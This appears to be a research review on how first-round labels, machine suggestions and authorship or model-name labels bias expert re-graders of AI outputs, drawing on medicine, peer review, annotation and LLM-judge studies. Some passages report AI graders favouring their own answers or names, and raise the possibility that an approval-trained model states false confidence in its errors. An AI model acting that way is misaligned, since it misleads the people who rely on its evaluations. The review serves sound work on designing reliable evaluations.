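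Reviewers of research proposals often kept their own score after seeing scores attributed to other reviewers. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues had 277 medical school faculty members score 47 proposals in a real funding competition, from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). After recording their scores, most reviewers saw an invented range of scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, that was entirely above or entirely below their own. Reviewers who saw such a range changed their score in 47.1% of cases. In a control group of 30 reviews, where reviewers could also revise but saw no other scores, nobody changed their score.

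Of the changes, 87% were by a single point, and all except one went towards the invented scores. For proposals that had received a middling score, the invented scores were randomly set higher or lower, and the direction made no difference to how often reviewers changed their scores. At the ends of the scale, reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time and raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. An expert who has found a serious fault may be harder to persuade than one who has found none. If this holds for AI outputs, a re-grader who has already spotted an error would often keep their verdict despite an "approved" label, while one who has found nothing wrong might change theirs after seeing "rejected".

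A much larger trial found no effect, although it tested something narrower. Stelmakh and colleagues suspected herding, meaning that later speakers in a discussion would follow the first. At the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, they picked 1,544 papers that reviewers had scored differently and that looked neither certain to be accepted nor certain to be rejected. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the rest.

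The requests worked well enough for a fair test. The reviewers who opened the discussions had given an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in the favourable group and 2.76 in the unfavourable group. But the conference accepted 21% of the papers in the favourable group and 25% in the unfavourable group. This difference is the opposite of what was predicted and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval puts the favourable group's acceptance rate between 8 percentage points lower and 1 point higher than the unfavourable group's, so any advantage from a favourable opening is probably small.

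This is good evidence that it hardly matters who speaks first, but reviewers may still have influenced one another. In both groups, they could read all the other reviews, and the spread of scores for a paper shrank by about a fifth as reviewers moved towards their average. They had also read the authors' replies by then, so some of this movement may have been a response to better information. To measure the influence of colleagues' verdicts, the researchers would have had to hide the reviews from some reviewers.

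Experts might also make the opposite mistake and cling to a view they have committed to. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 108 researchers, mostly PhD students in computing. Everyone reviewed the same invented paper, whose main result appeared in an animated chart. Half saw the animation stuck on its first frame, where the new method raised a rating only from 2.21 to 2.23 on a five-point scale. After they submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. The working animation showed a rise to 2.63, and the reviewers could then revise their scores.

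The participants showed no detectable sign of sticking to their first impression. If they had, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the control group, which had seen the working chart from the start. Their average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, against 6.04 in the control group. Their revised score for the quality of the evidence, the part of the paper that the chart affected most, was slightly above the control group's.

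The overall scores are weak evidence, though. Liu and colleagues measured the difference between groups as the chance that a random control reviewer scored higher than a random reviewer who had seen the frozen chart, with ties split evenly. This chance was 59% before the revision and 50% afterwards, which means no difference. But the confidence interval for the second figure runs from 40% to 61%, so the data are compatible with both full adjustment and none. The scores for evidence show adjustment more clearly. For those, the chance fell from 64% to 49%, and the interval of 38% to 59% excludes the original 64%, which rules out no adjustment at all.

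Reviewers in this experiment started from their own scores, so it tested whether they stick to their own judgments, not whether they defer to colleagues. The result is encouraging for the staged reveal because it suggests that people who have committed to a verdict still respond to strong evidence. But a colleague's verdict is weaker evidence than a corrected chart, and experts might well keep their own view when a colleague disagrees.

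Recording a view first does not prevent influence either, since the grant reviewers were still swayed by the invented scores they saw afterwards. The main benefit is that it preserves the blind verdict. Teplitskiy and colleagues could still award the money based on the original scores.

### Hard cases and senior colleagues

Experts probably rely on a colleague's verdict most when the case is hard to judge. Kerr and colleagues cite earlier work in which fewer than half of pathologists' diagnoses agreed for growths in the middle three of the five severity classes. Kathleen Kerr, the senior researcher on the randomised trial, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that this difficulty may explain why the effects were so large. *Examiners' annotations practice and purpose* reports a similar proposal about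 exam marking by Laming (2004), that earlier annotations sway examiners where the mark scheme leaves them uncertain.

There is little direct evidence for this explanation. In the experiment with the frozen chart, the 41 confident reviewers in each group ended up with identical average scores. The 13 unconfident reviewers who had started with the frozen chart stayed about half a point below the 13 in the control group, but Liu and colleagues treat this only as a lead for future work. None of these experiments varied the difficulty of the cases while keeping everything else the same. If the explanation is right, labels should distort judgments most where experts have no firm shared standard, as with the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues.

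The standing of both experts also seems to matter. In the firearms study, the odds that an examiner's proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times as high for higher-status examiners as for lower-status ones. Among the grant reviewers, the most-cited 10% changed their scores much less often than the rest, even after the researchers adjusted for confidence and career stage. Women changed their scores more often than men, especially in fields with few women. These findings fit the Scottish mammography records, in which junior second readers agreed more with senior first readers than senior second readers did with junior first readers.

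The fingerprint specialists did not adopt the famous expert's conclusions, so a prestigious name does not always sway experts. The grant reviewers also responded similarly whether they were told the other scores came from their own discipline or from data scientists. An expert's own status may therefore matter more than the credentials attributed to the other rater. In most re-grades of AI outputs, the first rater is an anonymous worker with less training than the expert, so that rater's verdict should influence the expert less than a fellow specialist's diagnosis would.

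Anonymity would not remove the influence of a colleague's verdict, though. Joann Elmore told The Medical Republic that doctors who know a colleague's diagnosis tend to agree with it because they want to support that person and avoid upsetting them. The grant reviewers had no such reason, since they and the other reviewers were anonymous to each other, yet they changed their scores almost half the time.

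## Do experts follow a machine's verdict and its stated confidence?

In most experiments with medical images, readers made more mistakes when an AI system, or what they believed was one, gave them a wrong suggestion. This happened even though experts might be expected to overrule a machine more freely than a colleague, since they don't have to worry about offending it.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

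*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, the radiologist saw a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and then chose a category. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves but presented them as an AI system's. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

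| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, help and harm each account for about 30 points. If they would have rated only 25% correctly, harm accounts for about 5 points and help for about 55. The comparison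 also assumes that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.

Some harm is still likely. When the suggestions were right, all three groups did about equally well, although ten years of practice should have given the very experienced group an advantage. The inexperienced readers were probably relying on the suggestions, and they had no way to rely only on the right ones. They gave the system a median of 9 out of 10 for accuracy and themselves 2 out of 10 for skill. Dratsch and colleagues also directly measured how far readers moved towards the wrong suggestions. When the system suggested too high a category, inexperienced readers had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

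In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect would be in a hospital. The high error rate matters less for re-grading, because first-round labels may be wrong just as often.

### Reading with and without the machine

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a small study published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten mammography readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and scored each one out of 100. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with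 it. Eye tracking also showed that their gaze paused slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, so they may have searched these images less thoroughly.

The readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a "normal" verdict. English second readers ignored a colleague's "normal", so a machine's may influence readers more, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

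The readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy women whose mammograms the tool had wrongly marked. It would have fallen if they had followed the marks and stayed the same if they had ignored them. Both results involve fewer recalls, so the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar shift. Three breast radiologists shared the reading of 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. With AI, sensitivity after consensus discussion fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI system alone would have had a sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 96%, so the radiologists moved towards its stricter standard for flagging a mammogram.

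In the individual readings, the radiologists withdrew 168 of their 572 alarms and raised only 6 new ones. Random inconsistency would have produced changes in both directions. However, nobody read the images a second time without AI, so the radiologists could have withdrawn alarms for another reason. About two-thirds of the withdrawals (111) were correct because the women were healthy, but the other 57 were for women who had cancer.

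The radiologists mostly dropped alarms they had been unsure about. They withdrew 39% of those in the weakest category of suspicion and 4% of those in the stronger categories. They also kept alarms about clear signs, such as calcifications (small calcium deposits), more often than alarms about subtle ones, such as distorted tissue structure. This fits the idea that cues have most influence in hard cases. In a re-grade of AI outputs, experts who see an "approved" label might likewise keep their firm objections and drop their tentative ones, some of which would have been correct.

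In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, and the very experienced readers were unaffected by the AI's false findings. Of the inexperienced readers' 30 ratings, 19 were "unremarkable" without AI, but only 7 were when the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm. For very experienced readers, the count was 19 of 30 both times. Nine readers are too few to establish that experience gives full protection, and the five very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

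The losses were also smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where participants gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's decision and could then revise it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Committing to an answer first may have made them harder to mislead, but the study also used different images and a different AI system from the others, which could also explain the smaller losses.

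### Radiologists in training

Two studies from 2026 tested radiology residents, who are doctors still in training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents 15 invented cases. Each case had a written description of the breast images and an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case came in two versions, one with an estimate that fit the case and one with a misleading estimate, and residents were randomly assigned which version they saw. Because the same cases appeared with good and bad advice, differences in case difficulty cannot explain the results.

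The ten residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a fitting estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents' accuracy was nearly the same with both kinds of estimate, at 90.7% and 89.3%. They also trusted the misleading estimates less, rating them a median of 1 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents.

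The advanced residents had an easier job than the radiologists in the mammography experiments. Someone had already found and described the abnormality, so the residents only had to notice that the risk estimate did not fit the description. Spotting an abnormality that the machine has missed is harder. Expert re-graders may face either situation, depending on whether the flaw in an output is obvious or hard to find.

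In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents rated 223 breasts without AI, then rated them again four weeks later with both the AI's output and their own first rating in view. They changed 9.7% of their ratings. That percentage includes ratings the AI agreed with, so it does not show how often the residents changed their rating when the AI disagreed. Seeing their first rating may also have made them less likely to change it.

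The changes brought the residents closer to expert opinion. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the residents rated 72.0% as suspicious before they saw the AI's output and 82.3% afterwards. Cîrlig and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of the AI's output from that of a second look, because the study had no group that looked twice without seeing the output.

### Machine or colleague

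Doctors may defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. If that result holds more widely, hiding a human rater's verdict while showing an automatic grader's would still expose re-graders to a similar influence.

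Knowing that AI advice can be wrong does not reliably stop experts from being misled by it. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

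Experts also ignore good advice from machines. When 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez notes that nobody measured why. The physicians may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, also warns of this opposite error, which it calls algorithmic aversion. Seeing a machine's verdict could therefore push some re-graders away from it and others toward it, and an average over all re-graders would hide both effects.

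### The machine's stated confidence

A machine's stated confidence could sway a re-grader whether or not its verdict does. To isolate the effect of confidence, a researcher would give different experts the same output and verdict and vary only the stated confidence, for example 60% or 95%. None of the reading experiments above did this.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues showed every resident a percentage, but that percentage was a risk of cancer, which is itself a verdict. The misleading estimates differed from the fitting ones by 33 to 80 percentage points and always fell in a different risk band (low, intermediate or high). A written interpretation changed with the number, so the residents could have followed the interpretation and ignored the exact percentage.

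One normal mammogram from the Nottingham study suggests that a low confidence score might even lead readers to discount the mark beside it. The AI tool marked three areas on the image, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious when they read the image without the tool, and only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them. That would explain why readers did better with the tool than without it on healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly marked, but a general reluctance to recall women would also explain it.

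Radiologists do seem to care about an algorithm's stated confidence. According to the European Society of Radiology's summary of a study of AI assistance with suspicious mammograms, radiologists' trust depended mostly on the algorithm's certainty, combined with a reasonable heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image). This is only indirect evidence that confidence sways experts' judgements, because they could trust an algorithm more without changing their verdicts.

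RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that Dratsch has suggested showing the system's confidence as a safeguard against automation bias. A radiologist who sees "55%" might well check the image more carefully. But the safeguard works only if the system's stated confidence is lower when it is wrong. A model that has learned to win approval may state equally high confidence in its mistakes, which would discourage the expert from looking for them.

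The same worry applies to confident wording. Sánchez thinks it plausible that chatbots' fluent, assured language makes doctors rely on them too much, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers cannot hide such wording from a re-grader, but hiding the confidence figure takes little effort, so it may be worth doing even if the figure's effect is small.

### Labelling text with a model's suggestions

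Developers now often have a language model label a text and ask people to review the labels, which is very close to an unblinded re-grade. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this arrangement with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, crowdworkers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York with themes from a list of 20, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

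Groups without suggestions chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. Groups that saw its suggestions chose 81 to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Adoption stayed within that range whether workers knew that the tags came from an AI or saw only the words "Suggested tags". Workers who saw suggestions took no less time than those who didn't and did no worse on comprehension questions, so they were not clicking through without reading.

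Schroeder and colleagues then used the crowd's labels to score GPT-4, as a developer might. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds all the right tags and adds no wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked without suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. Llama's score, for a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. A developer can correct such a score only with an estimate of how often people wrongly accept suggestions.

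The higher scores were not necessarily wrong. The themes leave room for interpretation, and the workers agreed only modestly with one another even without suggestions, so GPT-4 may sometimes have pointed out a theme they had missed. The experiment therefore shows strong convergence, but not how much of it was anchoring. The convergence did change the results. Workers found the theme of basing decisions on data in 4 excerpts when they worked alone and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions.

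Crowdworkers may also be easier to sway than experts. Schroeder and colleagues recommend repeating the test with specialists, and suggest that showing the model's confidence or some alternative tags might reduce the model's influence.

### Why equal agreement does not rule out a shared pull

Two later studies found much less influence, but both inferred this partly from how well people agreed. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 volunteers marked events in ambiguous video clips and classified them as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five clips from scratch and five that a model had already labelled. On a scale where 1 means identical labelling and 0 means chance, agreement between pairs of volunteers was 0.62 without the model's labels and 0.67 with them. Agreement with a consensus of all the volunteers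 who had labelled the clip barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64.

The volunteers relabelled half of the model's segments and left only 24% unchanged, so they were not accepting its work blindly. But they never deleted a segment. They may have been adjusting the model's version where they would have divided the clip differently themselves, much as people in the classic anchoring experiments adjusted too little from a number they were given.

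The consensus cannot show whether anchoring occurred, because it included the labels that the researchers were comparing with it. It also drew on volunteers who had seen the model's suggestions, so any anchoring among them would have shifted the consensus too. Gutiérrez and colleagues accept that similar scores do not show an absence of anchoring.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) concluded in *More Than Sum of Its Parts* that hints from a model had a negligible influence on their annotators. The researchers were building a collection of hateful and harmless posts that each combined a picture with text. Annotators saw a model's separate judgements of the picture and the text, with explanations, before judging the combination. As a check, the same annotators labelled 500 new posts without these hints. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without.

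Equal agreement does not establish this, because a hint that everyone sees can change all their labels in the same way. Suppose two people label 100 posts without hints. Both call 40 hateful, both call 40 harmless, and they disagree on the other 20, with each person calling 10 of those hateful. Kappa, which measures their agreement, is 0.60. Now suppose misleading hints persuade both of them to call 10 of the 40 hateful posts harmless. They agree on 30 hateful posts and 50 harmless ones and still disagree on 20. Kappa is 0.58, almost the same as before, even though both people now mislabel 10 posts that they had labeled correctly.

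The check by Sun and colleagues still has some value, because hints that settle people's doubts usually make them agree with each other more. Among Schroeder's crowdworkers, all five people chose just 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked alone, but 28 to 38% when they saw its suggestions. An effect that strong would probably have shown up in the hate-speech labels. A weaker one could have gone unnoticed, especially as the 500 posts were new and may have been easier or harder than the rest. The annotators had also worked with the hints before and might have learned to judge as the model does.

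After Sun and colleagues filtered the posts, kappa was 0.94 both with and without hints. This adds little reassurance, because the filter removed posts on which the annotators disagreed, which would have raised agreement anyway. A more informative test would give the same posts to one group with hints and another without, then count how often each group's labels match the hints. If some hints were deliberately wrong, the count would also measure how many errors people adopt.

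### People who had disagreed with GPT-4

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, could stand in for human graders. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two chatbot answers. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgement. People found the judgement reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

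Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better. Its written explanations could have pointed out flaws that people had overlooked. But the researchers did not show anyone an equally fluent argument for the opposite choice, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their judgments after reading any confident explanation. Most of the questions were also open-ended, with no answer key to show whether the changes were improvements.

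Such changes could noticeably raise the model's measured agreement with people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders 85% of the time on the first question of each conversation. If people had reversed their verdicts in 34% of the disagreements, agreement would have risen to about 90% without any change in GPT-4's judgements.

GPT-4's verdicts were sometimes badly wrong, too. In a test with ten maths questions, each graded twice with the answers in a different order, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings. It could solve one elementary problem when asked separately, but accepted a wrong answer to it when grading. Failures fell to 3 in 20 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and gave it that solution for reference. Human re-graders can take the same precaution by reaching their own verdict before they see anything from a model.

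## Does knowing which system produced an output change the grade?

A re-grader who sees a system's name may grade by the system's reputation, even without an earlier verdict to copy. Most experiments on this label outputs only as "human" or "AI", and find that lay readers tend to prefer whatever they believe a person wrote. Researchers know much less about how experts grade when told which AI system produced an output.

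### Swapping the labels

Suppose readers compare a person's text with a model's, both honestly labelled, and 65% prefer the person's. They may be responding to the writing or to the label, and honest labels cannot separate the two because the person's text is always labelled "human". Researchers therefore swap the labels for some of the readers. These readers will still prefer the person's text if they are judging the writing, but will shift to the model's text, now labelled "human", if they are following the label. A third group sees no labels, which provides a baseline.

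Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, ran this test with workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. The workers compared an encyclopedia introduction with a model's rewording of it, two summaries of a news article, or two arguments for the same position. A person wrote one text in each pair, and ChatGPT, Claude or Llama wrote the other. Each combination of task and labelling produced 1,800 choices.

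Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles and asked 556 people which version matched the style better.

| Share choosing the AI's text | No labels | Honest labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
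| Reworded introductions | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| News summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Arguments | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Literary styles | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

The texts are the same in every column, so the gap between correct and swapped labels measures the effect of the label. The gap is 32 to 37 percentage points among the crowdworkers and about 14 among the readers of Queneau. In all four rows, people slightly preferred the AI's text until they learned that an AI had written it.

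Zhu and colleagues report that correct labels increased the human text's share by 26 to 35% in relative terms. For the reworded introductions, that share rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, a gain of 16 points, or about a third of its starting value. For the arguments, their table implies a relative gain of 30%, not the 26% they give in the body of the paper. The AI's text gained even more, 17 to 22 points, when it was labelled "Human Generated".

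Two differences between the experiments could explain why their effects differ in size. The crowdworkers who saw no labels had to guess which text was human before they chose, so they already had AI in mind, whereas the readers of Queneau who saw no labels never saw AI mentioned. The correct label in the literary experiment also named Queneau and the translator, so some readers may have been responding to the author's fame rather than to the fact that a human wrote the text.

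A choice between a text labelled "human" and one labelled "AI" cannot show whether the first label helps or the second hurts, because the two labels always appear together. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) measured people's trust in a commenter separately under each label. Trust averaged 3.69 when the label was "human", 2.93 when it was "AI" and 2.83 when no source was shown. The "human" label therefore raised trust compared with showing no source, while the "AI" label did not lower it. If this holds elsewhere, the bias matters most when experts grade AI outputs alongside human ones, because in a re-grade of only AI outputs, none would have the label that raises trust.

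Labels have smaller effects when people rate one text at a time. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people without medical training to rate their trust in answers to health questions. On average, they trusted answers labelled "human" more than answers labelled "AI" (3.80 against 3.67 out of 5). But regardless of the label, they trusted answers written by GPT-4o more than those written by health professionals (3.85 against 3.62).

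*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similarly modest effect. People rated advice labelled "human" as more reliable and more empathic than advice labelled "AI", by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, but found it no easier to understand. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated questions labelled "ChatGPT-generated" as slightly less relevant and less well worded. The average ratings were all between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7.

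These results fit the large swings in the table. When two texts look about equally good, a slight influence is enough to change the choice. A re-grader who marks outputs right or wrong is in between, because a slight influence will change the verdict on a borderline output but not on a clear one.

A label can also change how closely people read. Sun, Wu and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found that they looked more at the answer when its label was "AI" and more at the label when it was "human". An expert who distrusts a system might check its outputs harder and find more of its mistakes. Those grades would be more accurate, but the system would look worse than a trusted one with the same number of mistakes.

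### Reviewers who use AI every day

Professionals who work with AI may not share the lay reader's bias. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code for *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. For each review, they randomized whether the accompanying message disclosed that the author had used AI and whether the author was labeled a "Level 1" (junior) or "Principal" (senior) engineer.

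At Microsoft, disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence (a change of −0.03 on a standardised scale, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty almost vanished among reviewers who had taken up AI themselves. Familiarity with AI is a plausible reason for the difference, since 98% of the Microsoft participants used it to write code, though the companies differ in other ways.

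The researchers did not check whether each engineer had noticed the disclosure, and an effect would be hard to find if many of them missed it. Some did notice it, since 28 of 238 written comments on code with the disclosure mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on code without it.

Engineers did rate identical code as better (by 0.15 on the same kind of scale), and its author as more competent (by 0.18), when the author was supposedly senior. This may be the more useful result for re-grading, because names of AI systems also imply a rank. An expert who knows that one output came from a company's flagship model and another from its cheapest has much the same information as an engineer who sees "Principal" or "Level 1".

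The label changed the engineers' overall impression of the junior author's code, but not the number of comments they wrote on it. A verdict based on specific faults may therefore be harder to sway than a general rating, although a count of comments does not show whether reviewers found the same bugs.

### When the grader is a model

Developers also use language models as graders, and researchers can easily show a model the same text under many different names. In some experiments the name changes the grade greatly, but in one large medical study, models were slightly less biased towards their own answers when they were shown the names.

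Models can be more sensitive to "human" and "AI" labels than people are. Haverals and Martin gave their literary task to 13 models. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The swing between correct and swapped labels was 34 points, compared with 14 among people. It was about as large when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain the models' behaviour.

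The name of the system also matters. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten blog posts and then pick the best post on each topic. Gemini picked its own posts 45% of the time when they were unlabeled, 11% when they carried its own name and 51% when they carried Claude's. Across the three graders, the name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Preferences shifted by up to 50 points, but ratings of qualities such as coherence shifted by no more than 12. The study covered only three models and thirty posts, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

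Those shifts could come from reputation or from models favouring their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by leaving out model names. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored the sets, which were labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "your own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not it was true.

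Chae and colleagues found no sign that the models favoured their own sets when the sets were unlabelled, after allowing for set quality and excluding two models whose scores varied too little to be informative (at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores). The label effect also appeared when the models graded research proposals, but it was smaller (0.20 points on a ten-point scale for the overall score), and proposals labelled "your own" scored slightly lower for feasibility.

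Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found the reverse pattern. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst with the names hidden. To measure favouritism, the researchers subtracted the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is 2 places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers.

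The researchers then showed the names for 200 of the questions, and favouritism fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. The drop is small but probably not due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15).

Three differences between the studies can reconcile these results. One is what the models graded. A medical answer reflects its author's style and standards for what a good answer should include. A model that ranks answers by the same standards will tend to favor its own, even if it doesn't know who wrote them. A set of ingredients from a fixed list has no prose, so there is less for this preference to act on. Physicians have not finished checking the medical answers, so in some cases a model may have been right to rank its own answer higher than the others did.

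Another difference is whether the grader has been told its own name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match positive and negative words with the names of AI systems. On the public website, it favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" in 98% of its answers. Through the developer interface, where no hidden instruction identified the model, the figure was 53%, close to chance. The figure rose to 94% when the researchers told the model that it was ChatGPT. When told that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time.

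So a name beside an answer can make a grader favour itself only if the grader knows that the name is its own. Ansari and colleagues do not mention telling the models who they were. If some did not know, the name "GPT-5.6" could not have made them favour themselves. This explanation is only a possibility, though, because matching words with names is very different from grading medical answers.

The third difference is that the measure Ansari and colleagues used cancels out any reputation that all the graders share, while the raw votes that Saraf and colleagues counted include its full effect. Suppose the name "Claude Opus" moves an answer up one place in every model's ranking, including Claude Opus's own. The average rank from the other models and the rank from Claude Opus both improve by one, so the difference between them, which is what Ansari and colleagues measured, stays the same. Showing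 the names may therefore have changed the rankings a good deal without changing this number.

A model grader can favour a familiar kind of answer, a name with a good reputation, or anything it believes to be its own work. Hiding the names deals with the last two biases but not the first. If an automatic grader produced the first-round labels in a re-grade, it may therefore have been lenient towards its own model's outputs even without seeing a name. Human experts did not write any of the outputs, but they may similarly prefer answers that resemble what they would write.

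A label that raises a rating does not necessarily make graders miss mistakes. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models proposed answers labelled as their own or another model's. Averaged over 40 model versions, the same text scored 0.10 points higher out of 7 when it was labelled as the model's own. But when the task was to correct wrong answers, all 34 versions in the comparison corrected every one, whatever the label. The mistakes may have been too easy, and because no version missed any, this test cannot show whether a label makes graders miss more.

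Graders can also disagree about which names deserve trust. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs and do they act on*, a small project on the forum LessWrong, three models decided whether to accept a piece of code or test it first, and only the name of the system that had supposedly written it changed. The names shifted the probability of acceptance by 0.03 to 0.19. Qwen was more likely to accept code attributed to Anthropic's models and less likely to accept code attributed to its own family; gpt-oss was less likely to accept the code when any name was shown, though the drop was smallest for OpenAI's models. The three had no common ranking of names. Human experts probably have differing opinions of AI companies too, so averaging a panel's grades could hide the influence of names, as it can with models' verdicts.

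### Experts who know the model's name

Almost all the evidence from human graders compares the label "AI" with the label "human", and much of it comes from crowdworkers, students and other lay readers. A re-grader usually knows that every output came from an AI system, so only the identity of that system is left to hide. No published experiment appears to have given experts the same output under different models' names.

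The closest evidence comes from a small hospital study, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), in which five physicians in Israel rated answers to difficult cases from their own practice. In the first stage, each physician put five cases to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical system, and knew which one was answering. In the second stage, they submitted five new cases and received four unlabelled answers to each, three from the same systems and one from a human researcher. The median rating of the systems' answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

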